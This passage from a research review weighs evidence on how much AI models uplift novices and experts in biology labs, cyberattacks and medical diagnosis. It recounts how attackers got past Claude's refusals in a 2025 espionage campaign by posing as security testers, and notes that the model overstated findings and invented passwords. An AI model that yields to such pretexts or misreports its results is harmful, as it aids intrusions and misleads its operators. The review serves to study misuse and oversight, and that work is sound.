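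*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, returned to that task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 had requested materials, and 56 of those were originally coded as having chosen correctly. But many of the 56 had ordered several items, only some of which were right. The analysts therefore checked the participants' notebooks and recorded what each person used in their last attempt.

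| The 60 people with models who requested materials | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong materials or method | 4 | 31 |
| Made a workable choice but failed at the bench | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original coding placed 44 of the 48 failures at the bench, where a novice's lack of manual skill is the obvious explanation, but the recoding left only 17 there. The other 31 people had chosen materials or a method that could not have worked, however skilfully they handled them. They made these choices at a computer, where a model should have been most useful, but in the transcripts the models often gave wrong advice. The recoding raises the success rate among people with a workable choice from 21 per cent (12 of 56) to 41 per cent (12 of 29).

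The recoding does not show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice. If the 31 had made a workable choice and then done as well at the bench as the others, 13 more would have finished, making 25 in all. But people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the 31 would have failed later anyway, so they give 41 per cent as an upper limit on the success rate at the bench.

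A participant may also make a wrong choice because they ignored a correct answer or left out information that the model needed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much less well than 2026 models do. Where a poor prompt produced a wrong answer, a better prompt or a better model alone would have produced the right one, so reading the transcript more closely won't divide the blame between the operator and the model.

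The recoded figures also cover only the people who had models. The control arm's notebooks would need to be recoded in the same way to tell whether the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching. There is a hint that the models' advice was no better, since completing this task was the only one of the 22 steps where the control arm was ahead.

Comparing heavy and light users within the model arm does not solve the problem. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse. This might mean the models were little help, but it might equally mean that people who were struggling asked more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

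SecureBio had taken a position nine days before the reanalysis came out, when Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that laboratory inexperience is a weak protection against misuse, and Mak worked on both pieces. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the coding, which would be easy because people's written records of what they used leave little room for interpretation.

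None of this changes the access effect, which is still a difference of about one person, but it does affect how long that result is likely to hold. Clumsy operators will be just as clumsy next year, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

### 832 banned accounts

The companies that run the models hold most of the records of real misuse. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned many accounts for malicious hacking with its Claude models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyse 832 of these accounts, chosen because the company had enough detail about what the users did. They summarise each account's activity and match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

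Among the accounts studied in Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A wide range of techniques, which security teams have traditionally taken as a sign of a capable attacker, was therefore a weak sign of skill here. Anthropic's explanation is that AI can now carry out highly technical work on a user's behalf. Four fifths of the accounts misused Claude Code, and someone who gives an agent a goal does not need to know the names of the techniques it uses to reach it.

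The explanation is plausible, but the figures depend on how Anthropic judged skill. Claude graded it from the users' prompts and choice of tools. It considered the expertise the work required, the operator's apparent ability, and whether the tools were custom-made or off the shelf. Claude may mistake an expert who writes lazy prompts for a beginner, or mistake a beginner for an expert because they pasted in a prompt from a forum or used a tool that another model wrote. These mistakes bring the two measured averages closer together. If the true averages were 14 and 22 techniques, and a quarter of the people in each group belonged in the other, the measured averages would be 16 and 20.

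The technique counts also leave out whatever the attackers did without Claude. An expert who already has a good tool has no reason to ask for another, so the most skilled users may know far more than 20 techniques but have needed help with only 20. The selection also favoured accounts with plenty of recorded activity, which would exclude many beginners who tried one thing and gave up. A technique count from Claude's logs is therefore a poor measure of the operator's skill, as Anthropic says, but the counts don't show that skilled and unskilled attackers now do much the same things.

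Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points are for the threat the user poses, including intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for the model's capacity to enable the harm and the type of interface, and up to 30 are for actual or potential impact. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest. They conclude that technical skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift a model provides.

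But the score does not measure uplift as a trial would, because it has no term for what the person could have done without Claude. Guru and colleagues add the three parts instead of multiplying them so that an account still scores when one part is missing, as when someone builds working malware but there is no evidence that they used it. They state that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed. This design makes sense for a company deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it is a drawback for dividing credit, because an expert who could have written the malware unaided and a novice who could not might get similar scores.

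The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues attribute the rise to attackers using AI more for work inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

Anthropic has an interest in these findings. It sells the model, decides which accounts to ban, uses the same family of models to grade those accounts, and cites the results in support of its safeguards. Evidence that Claude makes criminals more dangerous is embarrassing for the company, but it is also advertising for Claude's abilities. Independent graders could use a sample of the same prompts to check whether the skill grades are accurate.

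Anthropic made a stronger claim in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity it had disrupted since the previous December. According to CyberScoop's summary, the claim is that AI has removed the advantage in skill that state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes the report's caution that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable and novel that the company has found. Such cases can prove that a lone criminal has done something remarkable with a model, but to show that the advantage has gone, Anthropic would also need to know how often lone criminals and state hackers fail.

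### The espionage operation of 2025

Anthropic's best-documented case is also the one in which it quantified the human share of the work. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

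Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own and that people supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. The operators chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen passwords and keys, and decided what data to take. In one sequence described in the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes, so the operator contributed between 1 and 14 per cent of the combined working time.

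The company based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests. At times several requests arrived each second, faster than anyone can type, so software must have been sending them. But the pace does not show how much of the plan people had built into that software beforehand. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the framework that ran Claude and connected it to hacking tools, and that this was the hardest part of the system. Anthropic sees only what happens on Claude, so an estimate drawn from its logs will miss much of that labour.

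The operators also had to check Claude's results before acting on them, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work. CyberScoop counted at least four points in Anthropic's diagram of the attack where a person checked Claude's output or had Claude do more work.

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that outside experts disagreed about how autonomous the operation had been. The security researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everybody else. Kevin Beaumont,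 another researcher, complained that the techniques were all off the shelf. He also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that would help others recognise the attack. Klein replied that the company had shared the indicators privately.

Models have since taken over AISI's Zero Energy network with no human help, which weakens earlier doubts that a model could do such work. It does not prove what happened in September 2025, when the models were weaker. The objection that has held up best is from Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, who wrote that nobody outside knew which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Anthropic reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Even an accurate figure for the model's share of the work would not answer Easterly's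 objection, because it would not show what would have happened without the model.

### Shares of actions and causes of success

Suppose a log of a successful intrusion shows 1,000 actions, 990 by the agent and ten by the operator. The agent's share of the actions is 99 per cent. But each party's contribution to the success depends on what the other would have achieved alone, and the log is compatible with every possibility. These possibilities are listed below, with success scored as 100 and failure as zero.

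| Operator alone | Agent alone | Access effect | Operator's added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds | Fails | 0 | 100 |
| Fails | Succeeds | 100 | 0 |
| Fails | Fails | 100 | 100 |

In the second row, the agent did 99 per cent of the work, but the operator would have succeeded without it, though perhaps weeks later. Klein thinks the espionage operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. A state that can hire ten people might have carried it out anyway, in which case Claude mainly saved it money and time, or let it attack more targets at once. A lone criminal could not have hired that team. The access effect on success could therefore be zero for the state and 100 for the criminal, even if their logs were identical.

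The operator's small share can be just as misleading. Claude is trained to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers got past that by claiming to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. That claim was a tiny fraction of the operation's text, but without it or some other deception, Claude might have refused to do the rest.

An approval looks the same in a log whether it was decisive or worthless. Claude waited for permission before exploiting a weakness, so each approval was necessary for the work to proceed. If the operators approved everything, a simple script could have replaced them. If they rejected half of Claude's findings as invented, their judgement may have kept the operation from failing. The number of rejections would therefore be more informative than the operators' share of the effort, but Anthropic's report does not give it.

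Splitting an attack into actions is also partly arbitrary. A scan of a thousand machines can count as one action or a thousand, and the model's share of the work depends on which count is used. In penetration tests, researchers have sorted the operator's messages by purpose, which avoids giving a change of plan the same weight as a keystroke. But this doesn't show whether the agent would have changed the plan by itself.

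On a test system, researchers can find out what the agent would have done without a particular message from the operator. They can restore the network and the agent to the moment before the message, leave it out, and let the agent continue. If the agent succeeds in nine runs out of ten without the message, the message added little, and if it never succeeds, the message was probably essential. Researchers need the log to choose which moments to test. They can't reset the operator's memory, so they still need a control arm to find out what operators would have done without the model.

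## Whether people follow wrong advice or fail to use right advice

When a person with a good model does badly, they may have ignored right advice or followed wrong advice. If people mostly ignore right advice, trials that compare people with and without the model understate what it could do for someone who used it well, and the model's score when working alone is a better guide to future results. If people mostly follow wrong advice, the result depends on who can recognise it, which is a reason to report novices and experts separately. Researchers can't distinguish the two problems using a total score, and can do so using a transcript only if someone checks which suggestions were correct.

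Automation bias includes errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, the operator acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by spending an afternoon attacking a weakness that does not exist. In an error of omission, the operator overlooks something because the model did not flag it. A model's summary of a network might leave out the one vulnerable machine, so the operator never looks at it. Operators underuse advice when they do not ask for it, do not recognise that it is right, or do not act on it.

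### Points gained and points lost

Let a be the chance that the advice is right, r the person's chance of success after right advice, and w their chance of success after wrong advice. Then

assisted success = a × r + (1 − a) × w

Suppose a person succeeds at 50 per cent of tasks alone, 90 per cent after right advice and 20 per cent after wrong advice. If the model's advice is right 80 per cent of the time, the pair succeeds at 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76 per cent of tasks. That is 26 points above the person alone and 4 points below the 80 per cent the model would score if it could carry out its own advice.

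With p for the person's success rate alone, the access effect splits into a gain and a loss:

access effect = a × (r − p) − (1 − a) × (p − w)

Here the gain is 0.8 × 40 = 32 points and the loss is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points.

An ideal user would succeed whenever the advice was right and do as well as they could alone whenever it was wrong, scoring 80 + 10 = 90. The pair scores 14 points lower. Failing to use right advice accounts for 8 of those points (0.8 × 10), and following wrong advice accounts for the other 6.

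As models improve, more of the shortfall comes from underuse, unless people learn to rely on them more. If the advice is right 98 per cent of the time and the person's habits stay the same, underuse accounts for 9.8 points of the shortfall and wrong advice for only 0.6. People who rarely see a mistake may stop checking, but even if they failed every time the advice was wrong, they would lose just one point.

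The formula also shows how one model can help a novice and hurt an expert. Both people in the table get advice that is right 80 per cent of the time.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Success alone | 50 | 85 |
| Success after right advice | 90 | 90 |
| Success after wrong advice | 20 | 50 |
| Points gained from right advice | 32 | 4 |
| Points lost to wrong advice | 6 | 7 |
| Access effect | +26 | −3 |

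When the advice is wrong, the expert succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the novice 20 per cent. But wrong advice can also lower the expert's success rate by more, because the expert would have succeeded at most of those tasks without help.

This split assumes that the person working alone would do equally well on tasks where the advice is right and tasks where it is wrong. But tasks that are hard for the model are often hard for the person too. If the novice's success rate alone is 55 per cent where the advice is right and 30 per cent where it is wrong, the average is still 50 per cent and the access effect is still 26 points. However, the gain becomes 28 points and the loss only 2, because the novice would have failed most of the tasks with wrong advice anyway.

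### How medical researchers measure the parts

In a first-answer design, people commit to an answer before they see the advice and can revise their answer afterwards. Goh, Bunning and colleagues used this design in *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity* (2023). They showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with chest pain. The physicians answered questions about risk and treatment, then reconsidered their answers after reading advice from GPT-4.

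For the novice in the example, 100 tasks might come out like this:

| Advice | First answer | Tasks | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 40 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

The novice accepted a correction in 32 of the 40 tasks where they needed one, which accounts for the 32 points gained. They also abandoned a right answer in 6 of the 10 tasks where the advice contradicted it, which accounts for the 6 points lost.

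The design has two drawbacks. People who have committed to an answer may defend it, which would make them look more resistant to advice than they normally are. They also get a second look at the problem, which can improve their answer regardless of the advice.

Researchers can plant known errors in the advice instead of relying on the model's own errors. Models tend to make errors on hard tasks, so when people do badly after one, either the advice or the difficulty of the task may be responsible. Choosing at random which tasks get wrong advice removes that ambiguity. But researchers usually plant far more errors than a real system would make, and errors invented by a person may be easier or harder to spot than a model's.

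A planted-error study also needs people who work without advice. If it compares only right advice with wrong advice, the novice in the example appears to lose 70 points on each task with wrong advice (90 − 20). Only 30 of those points are harm compared with working without advice (50 − 20). The other 40 are help that right advice would have given (90 − 50).

### Weak and strong readers of mammograms

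In breast screening, the help and harm from a computer's advice may have cancelled out. Fifty professionals each read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from patients with cancer, once with a computer that marked suspicious areas and once without it. The original trial found no significant effect on how many cancers the readers detected, and no evidence that the computer affected more and less able readers differently.

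Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed the data. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the computer. They measured each reader's ability as the share of patients with cancer whom the reader sent for further tests, minus the share of healthy patients sent. They estimated how the computer changed the chance that a reader of a given ability would detect a cancer of a given difficulty.

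With the computer, the 44 weaker readers detected 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six strongest readers detected 14.5 percentage points fewer of the 15 harder ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

The harm to the strongest readers is less certain than the interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing where the estimated effects were large, which makes the intervals too narrow. They also identified the strongest readers from their results without the computer, and some of those readers were probably lucky. Without the computer, the six detected 40 per cent of the harder cancers and the others detected 29 per cent. If that lead was all luck, about 11 points of the 14.5-point drop would have occurred on a second reading with or without the computer. The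 researchers discounted this explanation because ability was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers detected (p = 0.08), but a result that close to significance is weak evidence that the two were unrelated.

There is firmer evidence that the computer was least useful where readers most needed it, since it correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. Readers may make an error of omission by taking the absence of a mark as a sign that nothing is there. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) tested this directly in *Automation Bias in Medical Decision Making*, using cancers the computer had failed to mark. According to Povyakalo and colleagues, radiologists in two follow-up studies with many such cancers detected significantly fewer with the computer than without it. But the reanalysis found no significant effect for unmarked cancers alone,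 so it doesn't show that missing marks caused the strongest readers' losses.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez reviews, tested for errors of commission (following wrong advice). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

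| Radiologists | After a right suggestion | After a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right, so the gap between experienced and inexperienced users may depend heavily on how often the suggestions are right. By the formula, the very experienced radiologists would lead the inexperienced ones by 14 points if half of the suggestions were right, but by only 4 points if 95 per cent were. In a study with an excellent model, skill could look unimportant even though it would still matter on the few tasks where the model failed.

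The experiment had no readings without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists would have done better without them, and it doesn't contradict Povyakalo's result. As in the invented example, experts can do better than novices after wrong advice even if the advice lowers the experts' performance more.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With nine readers in three groups, one unusual person could have changed these results. Experience may protect people better against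 false marks than against missing ones, because a mark directs the reader to something they can judge for themselves.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment on how experts weigh AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, with and without estimates from a 2019 image classifier (not a language model). The classifier was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, as judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, so most of the radiologists would have done better by copying its estimates.

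When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to the AI's but on average did not become more accurate. Seeing the AI's estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure, and these effects roughly cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine the two opinions with an equation:

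log of final odds = b × (log of the AI's evidence) + d × (log of the person's own odds)

The AI's evidence is the factor by which its estimate should multiply the odds of disease. If the two opinions were independent, an ideal reasoner would set both b, the weight on the AI's evidence, and d, the weight on their own opinion, to 1. The radiologists behaved as if b were 0.26 and d were 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16. An ideal reasoner would then put the chance at 80 per cent, but a reasoner using the radiologists' weights would put it at about 38 per cent.

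Giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its help, but in this model it can't make people worse than they were alone. The harm came instead from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence, though it was based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, an AI estimate prompted by the same shadow adds little, but it still makes the radiologist more suspicious. A hacker can make the same mistake with a chatbot. If they paste in the output that made them suspect a weakness and the chatbot agrees, they have learned less than they may think, because the chatbot had only the information they chose to give it.

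The researchers used a first-answer design with some radiologists to obtain both opinions. Others saw the same patients again after at least two weeks, to give them time to forget. Seeing the AI's estimate had no visible effect on a later reading without it. The main results were similar under both designs, which suggests that committing to a first answer did not distort them much. Bonus payments for accuracy made no significant difference, so laziness is an unlikely explanation.

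Radiologists also became somewhat more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used. They therefore had useful information to add, but they combined it badly with the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. The study of 140 radiologists that found no link between skill and benefit used data from this experiment, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

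### Where members of the public lost the answer

People using a chatbot can fail to get good advice that the model is able to give. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Doctors listed the relevant conditions for each of the ten scenarios, and the researchers checked at each stage whether at least one had appeared.

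| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model reads the whole scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Model talks to a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant gives a final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The table shows two separate losses. The models scored about 26 points lower in conversation than when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 participants left out important details in their first message, and only seven of those supplied more later. The models also made mistakes, such as giving opposite advice to two people who had described the same emergency in very similar words.

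Accuracy fell by at least another 31 percentage points between the conversation and the final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39 per cent were correct, so they picked out the right suggestions barely better than chance.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with models. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged where to seek help.

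These were 2024 models, and newer ones may ask better questions. The comparison with the model alone also favors the model, because doctors wrote the scenarios and included the details that mattered. Ordinary users have to work out which details to mention, and that takes skill. Many chatbot users in hacking trials face the same difficulty, since a beginner may not know which line of a long error message is important.

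Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61 per cent of cases, far more often than real people did, and their scores on each scenario did not predict the real participants' scores. An AI company that saved money by using simulated beginners instead of people in a hacking trial could therefore badly overestimate how much its model helps real beginners.

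### Doctors who received faulty chatbot advice

In recent trials, researchers have planted errors in advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes one such trial, with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and judging its output. Each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

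The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose recommendations included errors averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so this means a difference of about 28 points per flawed case. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of participants consulted the chatbot. If the errors affected only those participants, they scored about 40 points lower on each flawed case.

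But the trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from flawed recommendations with the lost benefit of correct ones. Some of the doctors who received flawed recommendations might have scored just as badly with none.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested a remedy. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and a coloured light that rated each recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9). Some of the improvement may have come from getting a second opinion rather than from greater caution, because each rating was an average from three other language models. A hacker with access to several models could also get a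 second opinion this way.

A study led by Sarah Jabbour and published in *JAMA* measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy both with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by over 11 points compared with working unaided, while an ordinary AI with explanations raised it by over 4 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by about 9 points, so the explanations did little to help clinicians catch its mistakes.

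*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the radiology experiment that compared formats of advice, also recorded how often radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's errors. When the top choice in a ranked list of five possible diagnoses was wrong, radiologists who saw the list gave the same answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was right. The figure was 25 to 31 per cent for those shown a single diagnosis and 30 per cent for those shown step-by-step reasoning, which also gave the largest gain in accuracy, 12 points over working without the model. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without the model, so not every match means that they followed its advice.

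Evidence is mixed on whether expertise protects people from chatbots' errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which wrong answers with fluent explanations reduced accuracy by about 21 per cent, but not among physicians. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. The Pakistani doctors had medical degrees and AI training, yet the planted errors lowered their scores. Protection probably depends on how well a person knows the particular problem. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased responses greatly reduced the benefit.

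### What carries over to hacking

Doctors in these experiments submit a diagnosis without learning whether it is right, but a hacker who follows wrong advice usually finds out at once, because the command fails or the flag does not appear, and can ask again. If each suggestion independently has an 80 per cent chance of being right, the hacker has a 96 per cent chance of receiving right advice within two attempts and a more than 99 per cent chance within three. If each attempt takes an hour, wrong advice causes many failures in a one-hour trial but almost none in a three-hour trial, where it mainly delays success. Such delays may explain why the experts in the reverse-engineering study spent longer on unusual code when they had a model.

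This calculation is optimistic because a model that has misunderstood a system may repeat the mistake. Novices are also more likely to recover by asking again if they can tell the model something new.

An agent reduces both losses that Bean and colleagues found, because it reads the target's responses directly and acts on its own conclusions. It doesn't rely on the operator to pass on important details or notice the right conclusion. The medical evidence on underuse therefore applies much more closely to chatbots than to agents.

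But some errors in hacking are hard to notice. When a model fails to mention a vulnerable machine, no error message appears. It can also be hard to tell whether a suspected flaw is real, because a failed exploit may mean either that the flaw doesn't exist or that the attempt was badly made. An operator who trusts a false report can lose days on it, and one who gives up too early can miss a way in. A penetration tester who reports a flaw without exploiting it may never find out that it was false. The aneurysm study is the closest medical comparison, since its readers also had to decide whether what a machine had found was dangerous or harmless. In that study, the inexperienced readers were the ones misled by false alarms. On a defended network, one wrong move may also alert the defenders and leave no chance to try again.

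None of the hacking trials described so far reports planting errors in the model's advice, and we know of no other published one that does. So we can't tell how much of the gap between assisted novices and the model alone comes from wrong advice and how much from right advice that the novices didn't use. Results from the biology studies are mixed. Novices working at a computer seem to have underused the models, while novices in the laboratory often received wrong advice from them.

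Researchers could plant errors in a chatbot's replies by altering them before the operator sees them. Planting errors would be harder with an agent, because the target's response would often reveal an error as soon as the agent acted on it. But researchers could alter what the agent reports to the operator, for example by adding a nonexistent vulnerability, and record whether the operator believes the report.

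## Whether a person still adds anything to a capable agent

Once agents can hack by themselves, it is uncertain how much a human operator still adds. If experts add a great deal, a test of the agent alone understates what a skilled attacker could do with it. If even experts add nothing, a beginner who only gives the agent a goal is as dangerous as a professional using it, and evaluators no longer need to recruit human participants.

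To measure what a person adds, researchers have to give people and agents the same tasks. Two 2026 studies did this, and their results seem to conflict. In a university hacking competition, an agent with no human help scored enough to come second. In a penetration test, an agent working alone never got beyond the outermost part of the network, while most of the people who had the same agent did.

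### Agents and students on the same 17 challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. The 17 challenges, worth a total of 7,700 points, were new, so no model could have learned the solutions in training. Participants could use a chatbot that offered three Claude models (Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Haiku 3.5), and the researchers analysed 2,299 messages between the chatbot and 38 participants.

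Meanwhile, the researchers ran four agents on the same challenges, each with all three models, for a total of 12 configurations. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge. The best configuration, a private company's agent running Sonnet 4.5, solved 12 challenges for 4,900 points, enough for second place. Its computation cost $96.32. (The paper also gives $95.32, the total of its cost table.) Claude Code with the same model scored 4,600, though this was with the best of six prompts the researchers tried.

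The software around the model mattered as much as the model. When running Sonnet 4.5, the four agents solved between 3 and 12 challenges. The two strongest could run any command and install any tools they needed, while the two weakest, both designed for CTFs, had only a restricted set. If the researchers had tested only the weakest agent, they would have concluded that people were still far ahead.

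Tang and colleagues think that people still have an advantage in reverse engineering, because the agents' solve rate was 10.47 percentage points lower than the human teams'. But that figure is the sum of the differences on three challenges. The average difference is 3.5 points, and it includes all the weak agent configurations. The best agent solved two of the three challenges, both of which at least 65 per cent of the human teams had failed to solve.

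These comparisons do not measure what an operator adds to an agent, because the students were not operating the agents that beat them. They used a chatbot and carried out its suggestions themselves. The difference between a team's score and an agent's score therefore reflects the effects of both the people and the interface.

One small part of the study did put people in charge of an agent. The developers of the winning agent helped it retry the five challenges it had failed. It solved two of them, which raised the score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to launch a program that needed a screen, on a machine without one. A developer who knew reverse engineering told it to read the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later asked it to search the code more widely.

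The developers' help added 800 points, about a tenth of those available, but several things inflate that figure. The developers knew how the agent had failed, and the agent got an extra attempt that it didn't get when working alone. They also helped only where it had already failed, so their help could not lower its score. Not all of the help took hacking skill. Anyone could have supplied the missing file if the agent had asked for it, and a better-equipped machine would have made the advice about the screen unnecessary.

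### Skill at using AI

Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate their own knowledge of security and to report how many security challenges they had previously solved with AI. They classified participants who had solved more than five as highly skilled at using AI.

| Security skill | Skill at using AI | Result in the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 85% solved at most one challenge |
| Low | High | 91% solved more than one |
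| High | Low | 2 of 3 people solved at most one |
| High | High | Generally the highest scores |

On these figures, someone who knows little about hacking but is used to working with AI does better than someone with the opposite strengths. But the last comparison involves only three people, and the percentages do not match the paper's own table of participants, which lists 22 people with low security skill and 22 with low AI skill. If three of the people with low AI skill had high security skill, the other 19 had low security skill. That leaves only three people with low security skill and high AI skill, and no share of three people comes to 91 per cent.

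The two kinds of skill are also hard to separate with this measure, because a person who has solved ten security challenges with AI has also practised security, regardless of how they rate their own knowledge.

The chat records are better evidence that skill at using AI matters, because they show what people did differently with the same models. Users with high AI skill succeeded in 62 per cent of the tasks whose outcome was known, and those with low AI skill in 27 per cent. The skilled users more often worked through a problem in stages, while the others often pasted in the challenge and asked the chatbot to solve it. Nearly all the refusals (91 per cent) occurred in conversations with people who were new to AI, one of whom had asked for somebody's social security number. Many participants later blamed the models for refusals.

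Security knowledge helped in a different way, by enabling players to give the chatbot useful context. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and noticed that the strongest players gave the chatbot information it could not otherwise have had, such as their theory of the challenge or a suspicious delay in a server's replies. Players without security knowledge tended to leave out this context and then spend a long time on a wrong idea.

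Participants rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the chatbot's commands after reviewing them, and typically returned the output within 23 seconds. Before the contest, most had said they would prefer to understand a command before running it. In these exchanges the operator was running commands and passing back the output, which an agent does faster.

Some of the weakest players repeatedly asked the chatbot for a full solution in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. The researchers compare this to playing a slot machine and put its success rate at 13 per cent, but their appendix defines that figure as the share of cases that ended in failure, so it is unclear how often this worked. One complete beginner, whose main difficulty was not knowing what to ask, did much better by using the chatbot as a tutor and finished second among the people with no experience.

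Agents should make some of this skill less valuable, because they collect their own context. Noticing that an agent is stuck or has wrongly reported success is a different skill, which the contest tested only in the developers' session.

### Forty testers and one autonomous run

Yu and colleagues' penetration test comes closer to measuring the operator's added value, because the AI-assisted participants used the same agent that was tested alone. Each of the 40 participants had eight hours on an identical copy of the network. The 20 with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Experts checked each reported weakness and scored its severity from 1 to 8. The participants were mostly experienced testers, so the study provides little evidence about novices.

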